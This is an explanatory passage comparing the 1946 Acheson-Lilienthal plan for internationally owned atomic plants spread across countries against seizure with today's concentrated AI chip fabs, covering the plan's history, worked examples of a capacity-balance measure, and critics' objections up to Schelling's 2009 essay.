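# Spreading internationally owned plants across countries as a guard against seizure: the 1946 atomic plan and leading-edge chip fabs

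## What were the 1946 control plan and today's leading-edge chip plants?

Five consultants wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the United States Department of State in early 1946. They proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every plant capable of producing the explosive material for atomic bombs, and should spread those plants across countries so that no government would gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. No such body was ever created. The factories that make processors for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raise a related problem today because there are few of them, governments treat their output as strategic, and most of the leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan, which China claims.

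### The plan of 1946

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy. They argued that no adequate defence against the bomb existed and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission, provided that on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States then needed a plan for its delegate to propose, which led to the study.

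Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three of the other consultants were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The fourth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed his lead in making the international Authority the centre of the plan.

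They worked for about seven weeks, toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March. They presented their study, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". The State Department published it for public discussion, without adopting it as policy.

The board first tried to make inspection work. Under the scheme most people had in mind, countries would promise not to build bombs, keep their own atomic industries, and let international inspectors check that they kept the promise. The board unanimously rejected this as a sole safeguard. Many of the steps in turning ore into a bomb are also needed to produce atomic power, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

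Inspection would also have been a heavy practical burden. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory for separating uranium. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. They would need to know as much as the operators, and someone might still invent a process that no inspector would recognise. The board doubted that able people would take such work, because the motive it offered was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

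The 1946 plan treated politics as a more serious problem than any of this. It reasoned that as long as governments ran plants that were a few steps away from making a bomb, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed to solve this through ownership. If only the Authority may lawfully mine uranium or run a separation plant, any such operation in other hands is a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants were confident that nobody could make a bomb or sustain a chain reaction without uranium, so control had a definite starting point.

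The Authority's property would therefore have started at the mine. Under the scheme in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium (a second metal that can yield bomb material once a supply of uranium is at hand), dig and refine the ore itself, and hold the stockpiles. It would also build and operate two kinds of plant:

- separation plants, like those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which extract the rare form of uranium that can explode;
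- production reactors, like those at Hanford in Washington State, which turn ordinary uranium into plutonium.

Research on atomic explosives would also belong to the Authority, which needed to know at least as much as anyone who might cross the line it drew between safe and dangerous work. National or private bodies could carry out other activities under licence, including running small research reactors, making radioactive isotopes and, some years later, running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which was altered so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. The plan kept inspection in a much smaller role, chiefly in the search for ore.

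On the day Acheson's committee forwarded the study, President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to represent the United States at the United Nations. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the worldwide distribution of its plants, but loosened the ownership requirement to "managerial control or ownership" and added punishment. Punishable offences included seizing any plant that the Authority owned or licensed, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalty. According to the Department of Energy, Lilienthal's board had left enforcement out to avoid wording that implied mistrust of the Soviet Union.

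Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with the bomb banned first, controls discussed afterwards, and the veto left unchanged. The commission still adopted the plan on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where it faced a Soviet veto, and by early 1947 it was effectively dead.

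*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026) describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the board's gentler original text before they rejected Baruch's version, but the archival evidence suggests they would have rejected the original too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The plan failed before any Authority existed to own the plants, so nobody has tested its guard against seizure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the narrower job of regulation and oversight.

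### How a fab makes an AI chip

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, builds up layers of microscopic circuitry on silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer yields many chips, or dies. Some fabs make memory chips, which store data, and others make logic chips, which compute. A leading-edge fab makes logic chips with the most advanced processes in volume production, and AI processors come from these fabs.

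The industry sorts its processes into generations, or "nodes", with labels such as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The label no longer gives the size of the smallest feature on the chip, as it once did (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

A fab that is not upgraded drops out of the leading edge within a few years. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading foundry, or maker of chips that other firms design, began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, when it was in its fourth year of 3-nanometre production. It planned to have five 2-nanometre fabs ramping up during 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Two further generations, A16 and A14, are in development.

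Printing patterns this fine requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of a far shorter wavelength than the eye can see. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, after decades of development and billions of dollars of investment. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

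A working fab requires more than machines. A new plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers then have to tune the process until each wafer yields enough working dies to make the business profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) counts both the building cost and this hard-to-copy skill as barriers to entry.

A processor die is of little use for AI on its own. Training or running a large model means moving enormous amounts of data between processor and memory, and the processor sits idle while it waits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this waiting by stacking several memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three firms share the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

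Advanced packaging then joins the pieces. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of very dense wiring. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work worldwide, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Packaging used to be a low-technology last step, but it now helps determine the speed, power use and heat of the finished product, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains. A bad joint can waste several expensive dies at once.

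An AI chip needs an advanced logic die, fast memory and a package that connects them, and a manufacturer that lacks any one of these cannot finish the product. More than one step can run short at the same time. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages at TSMC in both of its newest processes and in packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the available supply.

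### Few plants, strategic output, ordinary goods

Companies own all of these plants. TSMC's shares trade in Taipei and New York. It holds its foreign fabs through subsidiaries, including the wholly owned TSMC Arizona and a majority-owned venture in Japan. Samsung and Intel own their fabs. No international authority owns, operates or licenses a chip plant.

Existing proposals for international control tend to rely on monitoring the plants. The notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggest monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and packaging, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. This is much closer to inspection, which Lilienthal's board distrusted, than to the international ownership it recommended.

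The case for comparing fabs with atomic plants rests on how few fabs there are and what they make. Sastry and colleagues compare uranium processing with the making and use of AI chips, and find chip production even more concentrated. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Computing power is also the ingredient of AI that outsiders can most easily see, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

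The parallel has limits, according to the same paper. Uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors find it at a border, but chips are not radioactive. A stolen bomb design is little use without fissile material, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a trained AI model can run it on far less hardware than its training took.

Commerce, though, is the bigger problem for international ownership of the plants. The uranium market of 1946 was tiny, and the Authority could have supplied the few commercial users itself. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Smartphones brought in 29 percent of its revenue and cars 5 percent. Another 58 percent came from "high performance computing", a category that includes laptops and game consoles as well as AI processors. The 3-nanometre process is used to make chips for both phones and data centres.

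Under the 1946 plan, a separation plant outside the Authority's hands would have been strong evidence of a weapons program, because hardly anyone had an innocent use for one. The same inference is weaker for fabs, since one outside international control might be supplying a phone company, and a government that took one over might only want chips for its car industry.

The word "seizure" also covers two events. In a host seizure, the state where an internationally or foreign-owned plant stands (the host state) takes control of it, as the United States would if it took over TSMC's fabs in Arizona. In a conquest, a state gets the plants by attacking the territory where they stand, as China would if its forces captured the fabs in Taiwan. Lilienthal's board designed its safeguard against host seizure, while the fear about chip plants today is mainly of conquest.

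## How was spreading the plants across countries supposed to guard against seizure?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumed that a host state could seize the Authority's plants whenever it chose. No international guard could hold a factory against the host's army, and the report dismissed a United Nations guard as "little more than a token". Its safeguard was to leave a state with little to gain from seizure. A government that took the plants on its soil would find very little material ready for bombs, and its rivals would still have similar plants on their own soil. The seizure would also reveal its intentions a year or so before it could use what it had taken.

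In 1946, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and an American government could have taken them back at any time, even if their legal owner had changed. Other governments could either trust American intentions or start secret bomb projects of their own. The consultants argued that these governments would feel safer only when the Authority was running the same dangerous operations on their territory. They thought building bomb-capable plants in more countries would help prevent atomic war because they believed that fear of the one country already able to make the bomb was driving other states to seek it.

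Spreading the plants was also meant to protect states if the whole scheme failed. One of the board's tests for any plan, set out in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was what position states would be in if the plan broke down. If the United Nations or the Authority collapsed, each host country would keep the plants on its own territory, so no single government would end up with them all.

### Which country gets a plant

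The consultants thought the charter would probably have to contain a systematic plan for locating the Authority's plants and stockpiles. The plan would aim for a "strategic balance", in which no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants and stockpiles on its own territory. Putting the plan in the charter would bind the Authority's managers, who would otherwise face constant pressure to build where costs were low or where a government lobbied hardest.

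They had reason to expect such pressure. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off a great deal of heat. The reactors at Hanford ran too cool to generate electricity, but the board expected the Authority to design hotter ones, and countries short of coal or water power would want them. If economic need decided where the reactors went, the balance between countries would depend on which of them lacked coal or water power.

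The board therefore wanted production plants allocated among countries on security grounds, but let each host choose the site within its borders. Only moving a reactor to another country changes who could seize it, so the balance between countries did not depend on the site within each one. The Authority would hand over electricity at the plant's output terminals, or supply steam, and the host would decide how to distribute and use it. The board was content to let ordinary economics determine where to put the safer power reactors that others would run under licence, and even suggested that interested countries bid for them.

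Mines were harder to fit into the scheme because nobody can move a uranium deposit. But the Authority would not need to work every deposit at once, so it could influence the balance by choosing which mines to run and where to keep the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* listed this among the "extremely difficult" policy questions that the negotiators would have to settle.

The 1946 plan did not name the host countries. Baruch's delegation discussed the matter with American military officers in August 1946, and according to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner expected little trouble. He reasoned that the large plants would naturally go to the five permanent members of the Security Council, because they were the chief industrial powers as well as the strongest military ones. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's colleagues, foresaw considerable pressure from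 poorer countries that wanted power plants.

Eberstadt also opposed letting the Authority decide plant locations on its own. He suggested it might need the approval of the Military Staff Committee, a United Nations body of officers from the five permanent members. General Groves agreed that the committee should have power over where the large plants went.

### Why seizure would be hard to misread

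The board wanted the plan to produce danger signals, meaning acts that other states would immediately interpret as preparation for aggression. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the seizure of one of the Authority's plants an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal". International staff would be working inside when the soldiers arrived, and their governments would soon notice if the staff stopped reporting. The host could hardly pass the seizure off as a dispute over paperwork, since it had accepted a treaty under which only the Authority could run such a plant.

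The consultants were thinking of public opinion as well as foreign ministries. They attached great importance to signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", presumably because democratic governments would have to persuade voters to support a response. Troops at the gate of an international plant would be such a signal, whereas an inspector's finding that some plutonium was missing from a lawful national plant would invite months of argument about measurement errors.

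A government could avoid giving this signal by building its own plants in secret, but that would be slower than seizure. It would also have to hide a complete programme, from uranium mine to finished bomb, and the board thought that an effort large enough to be worth making would be too large to conceal.

### A simple measure of the balance

The consultants never said how equal the distribution had to be. The measure used here is this reference's own. If a seizer holds a share *s* of the world's capacity, its position against everyone else is

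*s* / (1 − *s*).

A result below 1 means the others together can produce more than the seizer. Suppose five states each host one plant of the same size, and one of them seizes its plant. Then *s* is 0.2 and the result is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the other four hosts together have four times the seizer's capacity.

If three of the five host countries are allies and seize their plants together, as critics of the plan feared, they hold 1.5 times the capacity left in the other two (0.6/0.4), and the balance fails even though every plant is the same size. If one country hosts 90 percent of the capacity, as the United States might have in the early years while the Authority was still building abroad, seizing its plants would give it 9 times the capacity left elsewhere.

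For hosts with equal capacity acting separately, the measure is 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of hosts. It is 1 for two hosts, 0.5 for three, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten. The first few hosts therefore provide most of the protection against a lone seizer. Adding more helps mainly by raising the number that would have to conspire to hold half the capacity.

The measure adds up the other hosts' capacity as if they would pool it, but they might not. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says a seizure would leave other nations free to respond "either alone or in concert". Together, the four remaining hosts would have four times the seizer's capacity, while a single host would only match it. Even a match is enough to support the report's most modest claim, that a seizure need not put the other hosts at a disadvantage.

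### How much time the others would have

Each side's share of capacity determines how a contest would go once both are producing. Whether the seizer gets a head start depends on the warning time, which is the time between a visible seizure and the seizer's first useful output from the plant.

The board estimated that a state that seized plants would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Baruch was more worried, and in his speech, *The Baruch Plan*, he told the United Nations commission that a state might produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he put the warning time at three months to a year, according to Leneice Wu, whose 1972 history of the negotiations for Congress is also titled *The Baruch Plan*. Wu could not find out where he got the three-month figure.

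The two public estimates are further apart than they look, but in the board's favour, because Baruch was talking about one bomb and the board about a militarily important number. Baruch added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. His serious disagreement with the board was about secret preparation. A state that had already designed a weapon, trained its teams and equipped its workshops would have much less left to do when it sent in troops.

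In an example with invented figures, the world has five plants, each able to make enough material for one bomb a month. Ten bombs are enough to matter in a war, and nobody holds any material at the start. A state that seizes one plant then needs ten months to make the material and two more to turn it into weapons, which gives the twelve-month warning that both Baruch and the board had in mind.

The other four hosts can together make material for four bombs a month. To build ten bombs, they need two and a half months for the material and two for the weapons, four and a half in all. They can therefore spend seven and a half months deciding what to do and still have ten bombs as early as the seizer. Seizure brings no lead as long as the others can produce before the warning time ends.

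| Who seizes | Share *s* | *s*/(1 − *s*) | Seizer has ten bombs after | Others need, once they start | Time the others have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five equal hosts | 0.2 | 0.25 | 12 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Three allied hosts of the five | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5.3 months | 7 months | None |
| One host with 90% of capacity | 0.9 | 9 | 4.2 months | 22 months | None |

The bottom two rows show that concentration gives the seizer more capacity and lets it produce useful output sooner, while delaying everyone else's first useful output. When one host has 90 percent, the others would be almost 18 months late even if they started on the day of the seizure.

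The comfortable margin in the top row depends on the other hosts cooperating. If only one responds, it needs the same twelve months as the seizer and has no time to deliberate.

### Why the board wanted small stockpiles

In the worked case, making material takes ten of the twelve months. A state that seized a plant with material already in store could skip some of that work. The board therefore wanted the Authority to keep its stocks as small as sensible engineering allowed and to hold them as far as possible in a form unsuitable for bombs.

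Suppose each of the five hosts has enough usable material on its territory for four bombs. A state that seizes its plant and stockpile needs to make material for only six more, so it has ten bombs after eight months instead of twelve months. The other four hosts together hold enough material for sixteen bombs and need only the two months it takes to build the weapons, so they have six months to decide whether to start.

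If each host holds enough for nine bombs, a host that seizes its plant is ready in three months, Baruch's lower figure, and the others have one month to decide. If each holds enough for ten, every host is two months from a usable arsenal, and the others must begin on the day of the seizure.

The stockpiles are equal in every one of these cases. An equal distribution keeps the seizer from ending up with more than the others, but it does not preserve the warning. With large, evenly spread stockpiles, governments would still be very nervous, because each would know that a few weeks of hesitation could leave it behind. An uneven distribution is worse still. If only the seizer's country holds material for four bombs, the others have three and a half months to decide instead of six.

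The board hoped that denaturing would further slow a state that seized a plant. Denaturing meant mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot separate from it. To separate them, the state would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas of Lilienthal's board, estimated the delay in a public statement on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in April 1946. They thought a state would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had a plant ready to run, it would need only "some months". They advised against counting on a full year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

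The board's own scheme included such plants, and the Authority would have put them in several countries. A host with both a separation plant and a denatured stockpile on its territory could seize them at once, and its delay would then be a matter of months. Keeping the two in different countries could restore some of the lost time. Baruch told the commission that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, and Wu noted in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice.

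Finished bombs would shorten the warning most. At the August meeting Gordon, a member of Baruch's delegation, pointed out that the warning would be very short as long as bombs existed anywhere, and considerably longer if states had destroyed and outlawed them all. But General Lemnitzer argued that if no international force held any bombs, the first state to build some would have a strong incentive to use them.

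General Cabell proposed an extreme form of spreading to get around this. Several powers would each hold different components of the bombs, so that none could use them alone, and the Security Council could call the parts together when it needed them. According to the Department of State notes, the others at the meeting objected that a great power could veto the call, and that the time needed to assemble the bombs would defeat the purpose of having them ready.

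### What other states would do with the warning

A warning protects nobody unless someone acts on it. The consultants described two quite different responses and did not choose between them.

One response to a seizure was to arm. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the United States would have time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". In other words, once one state had seized its plants, the others would seize theirs. The balance of plants was meant to give states an even start in an arms race, which the consultants hoped would make starting one pointless. This also explains why they insisted on similar plants in other countries rather than a few in neutral ones. A plant in a small neutral country would be out of the aggressor's hands, but it would be of no use to the governments that had to respond.

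The other response was to attack. Wu quotes a story that one member of the group told during the drafting about an imaginary country called Ruritania. Its ruler, the Pooh-Bah, decides to break the agreement, removes the denaturant from the material in a plant on his territory, and sends soldiers to clear out the Authority's staff. Even with scientists working for him, he is about a year from a bomb. The member countries ask what has happened to their people, get no satisfactory answer and go to war. They fight with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the atomic plant first.

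An attack of this kind does not depend on a balance of plants, only on bombers being able to find and reach the seized plant and on governments being willing to fight early. If the other countries were certain to attack and could win a conventional war, a host with most of the world's capacity would be in nearly as much danger as one with a fifth. The balance matters most when the other countries are unable or unwilling to fight such a war and have to match the seizer's weapons instead.

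Oppenheimer told a small group at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946 that he was confident Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation who was there, was not persuaded. He wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but the other powers still had not prepared. He doubted that official confirmation would have made them fight.

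The comparison with German and Japanese rearmament is fair up to a point. That rearmament came in steps, whereas the board had designed its signal to be sudden and unmistakable so that governments could not ignore it. But Hancock had identified the assumption that the rest of the scheme depended on. In the worked case, four hosts with four times the seizer's capacity are still six weeks late if they take nine months to agree on a response.

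### What Baruch added

The board left the form of the response to governments. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told the consultants at the start that punishment was a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought technical advisers would be presumptuous to recommend one. Wu recounts that the consultants privately expected a violation to lead to war.

When Baruch's group complained that the plan was only a warning device, Lilienthal agreed. He and Acheson replied that absolute security was impossible. Lilienthal's and Acheson's groups both opposed writing punishments into the plan, apparently because they thought this was politically unworkable at the time.

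Baruch went ahead with President Truman's approval. In *The Baruch Plan* he asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing "any plant or other property belonging to or licensed by the Authority";
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
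- creating or running dangerous projects without its licence or against its terms.

The Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, cabled the main parts of the speech home from Washington the same day. His cable, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946), gives the clause on seizure in the same words. The clause covers more than the board's siting plan did. "Other property" would include stockpiles and mines, and "licensed by" extends the offence to plants the Authority did not own, such as a national power reactor running under its licence.

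Baruch left the severity of the penalty for each offence to the nations that would negotiate the treaty, but insisted that they settle it in advance. He was trying to cut the time that other states would spend deciding what to do after a seizure. They would have settled the punishment when they signed the treaty, so they would only have to establish that the seizure had happened.

The veto was an obstacle to this, because under the United Nations Charter the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. If Admiral Turner was right about where the large plants would go, every host of a large plant would be a permanent member, and any that seized its plant could veto its own punishment. Baruch's demand that no veto protect a violator was therefore closely tied to the siting plan, though he may have had other reasons for it.

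It was also a reversal for Washington, which had insisted on the veto when governments drew up the Charter, because it would not let others order American forces into action. When Baruch later asked the military chiefs about his control plan, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air forces supported them.

The American delegation also looked for a way to respond to a seizure without a vote in the Security Council. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack. In a later memorandum, which Wu summarises, the delegation suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include certain preliminary steps. If the negotiators had included the seizure of a plant among those steps, other states could have treated it as an armed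 attack and lawfully struck the plant in the months before it produced a bomb.

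## Why did critics doubt that a balance of plants would hold?

Most members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission accepted spreading the plants across countries, but they never agreed on where to put them. The commission's scientists made the case for dispersal in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), where they ranked what a state might seize by how dangerous it was. Stocks of concentrated nuclear fuel came first, because a state could turn them into weapons fastest and in fairly small workshops. Plants that produced such fuel came next. Mines came last, since a state that seized one would also need a plant to process the ore. The scientists thought that wide dispersal and small stocks would limit how much a state could capture in any single seizure.

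This is a weaker claim than saying there would be a strategic balance, which also depends on who holds the plants the seizer does not get. The scientists did not address who would hold them. They had studied whether control was technically feasible and offered no view on its political feasibility.

Almost two years later, in October 1948, the Swedish delegate, Rickard Sandler, still listed the location of plants and the distribution of quotas among the important unsolved questions, according to the record of the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948). He thought the majority's plan rested on sound principles and was the best available basis for discussion. But the UN Atomic Energy Commission had already declared an impasse in May, in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), and had given up trying to draft a treaty.

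### Nations or alliances

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Lilienthal's board wanted a strategic balance "between nations", so that no country would fear the plants in another that suddenly turned aggressive. That wording treats each government as acting alone. But by 1946 the main division in world politics was between two groups of governments, and a distribution that was fair to each nation could look very lopsided to the smaller group.

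The American scholar D. F. Fleming later tried to work out how the plan would have looked from Moscow. In *January 1946–July 1949*, a chapter of his history of the Cold War, he asked whether the Soviet Union would have received as many primary plants as the United States. He thought it more likely that the world would have been divided into areas with the same number of plants each: the United States, Britain, western Europe, East Asia, India, Latin America and the Soviet Union. He pointed to the Atomic Scientists' Committee of Great Britain, which supported the 1946 plan and wanted any seizure to leave the other nations with "an overwhelming superiority in the production of fissionable material".

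If each of Fleming's seven areas had one plant, a Soviet government that seized its own would have, by the share measure, a sixth of everyone else's capacity. The same is true of any other area acting alone. But if the United States, Britain, western Europe and Latin America acted together, they would hold four of the seven plants, and only one of the other three would be in the Soviet Union.

Soviet negotiators could have asked for as many plants as those four areas had combined, which would give each camp four. But the Soviet Union would then have four times as many plants as the United States, and its government could seize them all with a single order, while the other camp would need several governments to act together. When one camp is a single large state and the other is a group of states, no distribution can give equal numbers to both the camps and the individual countries.

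Admiral Turner expected the large plants to go to the five permanent members of the Security Council, but that arrangement has the same problem. In 1946 the five were the Soviet Union and four governments that Moscow had reason to see as being on the other side: the United States, Britain, France and Nationalist China.

The balance could also shift if a country with a plant changed sides. The Chinese civil war ended in 1949 with the Communists in control of the mainland, as Wu notes in *The Baruch Plan*. If the Authority had built a plant in China in 1947, a split of four plants to one in the West's favour would have become three to two. The Authority could hardly have moved the plant, and the new government would probably have refused to allow it.

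The UN Atomic Energy Commission gave at least some attention to groups of states. Its *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has an entry for the "supremacy of one nation or group of nations", with pages in the second and third reports. The index also shows that the principles for locating dangerous activities and stockpiles were on the list of subjects for specific proposals. But Sandler made his complaint after all three reports, so whatever they said about location had not resolved his concern.

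### Who would choose the sites

Lilienthal's board had hoped to keep politics out of the choice of plant sites by writing the rules into the charter. Someone would still have had to apply those rules and revise them as the technology changed. The United Nations commission decided by majority vote and approved Baruch's plan without Soviet support, which gave Moscow reason to expect that it would be outvoted in an Authority run the same way.

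At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko objected that the proposed agency could permit or forbid countries to build atomic plants, and called it an "obedient tool of American industrialists and financiers". He said the Soviet government would not put any branch of its economy under foreign control. He also complained that a simple majority, dictated to by the United States, would decide on punishments. He did not make the same complaint about the choice of sites, though presumably a majority of the same states would have made that choice too.

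The Soviet Union also had an economic stake in the sites. According to Fleming, the United States had plenty of developed coal, oil and water power, whereas in some large regions of the Soviet Union moving coal or electricity was almost prohibitively expensive. A rule that kept the number of plants equal would therefore have put a ceiling on Soviet plants. If the United States wanted two production reactors and the Soviet Union wanted ten, the Authority would have had to refuse the Soviet request or build eight more reactors in the United States than Americans needed.

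The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) that the plan asked the Soviet Union to let a body with a Western majority control a source of power that the Soviets needed more than the Americans did.

Supporters of the plan had a partial answer, which was that the ceiling applied only to dangerous plants, not to the safer power reactors that countries could run under licence. But those reactors would have burned fuel from the Authority's production plants. Fleming assumed that Soviet power reactors could have used no more fuel than the production plants on Soviet soil made. If so, the ceiling on dangerous plants would also have limited the safer reactors.

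Soviet delegates preferred quotas. Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly in 1948 that dividing raw materials and atomic fuel equitably among countries would offer a way out of the deadlock. A quota written into a treaty obviously appeals to a country that expects to lose votes, because the majority cannot take it away. But Vyshinsky offered quotas as a replacement for international ownership. Each government would have run its own plants on its allotted fuel, an arrangement Lilienthal's board had rejected at the start.

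The negotiators could in principle have combined the two, with the Authority owning the plants and the treaty fixing each country's share. The majority's proposals did include quotas. Fixed shares would have given states that feared being a permanent minority the kind of treaty safeguard Sandler wanted. But the shares would have reflected the alliances of the year the treaty was signed, and could not easily have been adjusted after an event like the Communist victory in China. Letting the Authority change them would have required the minority to trust the majority.

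### The years before the balance existed

Even a perfectly balanced set of plants would have taken years to build. The consultants described the strategic balance as a feature of the plan "in full operation", and until then all the working plants would have been American. They assured readers that if the plan broke down before then, the United States would still hold a "favorable position" in atomic weapons. The journalist I. F. Stone singled out this assurance in *The Nation* in April 1946, in a passage Fleming quotes. Stone described the American terms as "an immediate quid for a distant quo" and thought the assurance would alarm people abroad.

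Judging by wartime construction, the wait might have been long. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost $545 million and employed 25,000 construction workers at its peak. Hanford cost $350 million and employed 45,000. The Authority would have had to repeat work on this scale in several countries, some of them badly damaged by the war, with engineers who mostly lived in the United States. Meanwhile, according to Fleming, the United States would have kept making bombs and handed over its information and plants in cautious stages.

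In the UN Security Council, Gromyko objected most sharply to the order of those stages. He said Baruch's plan had a detailed programme for controlling mines and other sources of raw material, but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. Other countries would lose control of their uranium first, while the United States kept its factories and its freedom of action. In 1947 the Soviet Union had proposed that international control and inspection cover all existing fuel plants as soon as the treaty took effect.

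He had identified a real weakness in the safeguard. If the treaty had collapsed after the Authority took over the mines but before it built plants outside the United States, the United States would have held all the working plants, and other states would have had no plants and perhaps no ore. The inspections Gromyko wanted would not have changed this, because inspectors could not have stopped an American government from taking the plants back. Only plants in other countries could have done that, and nobody could have built them by the time the treaty took effect.

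American military leaders disliked dispersal for a different reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946) was written before the consultants' plan and deals with a proposal to give the Security Council a pool of bombs. The chiefs could not find a place to keep the bombs, because the Council had no territory of its own and they doubted that governments would agree on one custodian. Dividing the bombs among several countries, they said, would give each country "ready-made surprise weapons". They also worried that an unscrupulous power might capture the pool.

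A plant is less dangerous to hand over than a bomb, because a state that seized one would still need, by the board's estimate, a year or more to build a useful arsenal. But dispersing plants might also have troubled the chiefs, who thought a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to produce atomic explosives with outside help in obtaining specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty years without it. If the Authority built a plant in such a country, that wait could shrink to about a year from the day its government decided to seize the plant. The United States would have created a balance by making its rivals much stronger.

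The chiefs' estimate also proved far too long, at least for the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped it, so it did not start entirely from scratch. Still, its bomb might well have arrived before the Authority had finished building plants abroad. The "favorable position" was probably much more temporary than either Washington or its critics supposed.

### Equal plants and the race to be first

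The objections of the 1940s were mainly about an unfair or unfinished distribution of plants. Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for work on conflict and cooperation, raised a problem that would remain even if the distribution were perfectly fair. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2009 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, he asked what would happen if governments destroyed all their nuclear weapons but could still build more.

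Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He expected perhaps a dozen countries to keep detailed plans for rebuilding weapons quickly and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack, and to hold drills. In a serious crisis, each government would know that its rival could rearm, and that whichever side got the first few weapons could use them to threaten the other or destroy its plants. Each would therefore have a reason to start rearming early, and would know that the other did too.

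He was writing about disarmament, not internationally owned plants, but his argument casts doubt on the number of bombs that the consultants thought would matter. In the earlier example, each of five hosts could make material for one bomb a month and needed two more months to build weapons. The other four hosts had seven and a half months to decide because the seizer needed ten bombs.

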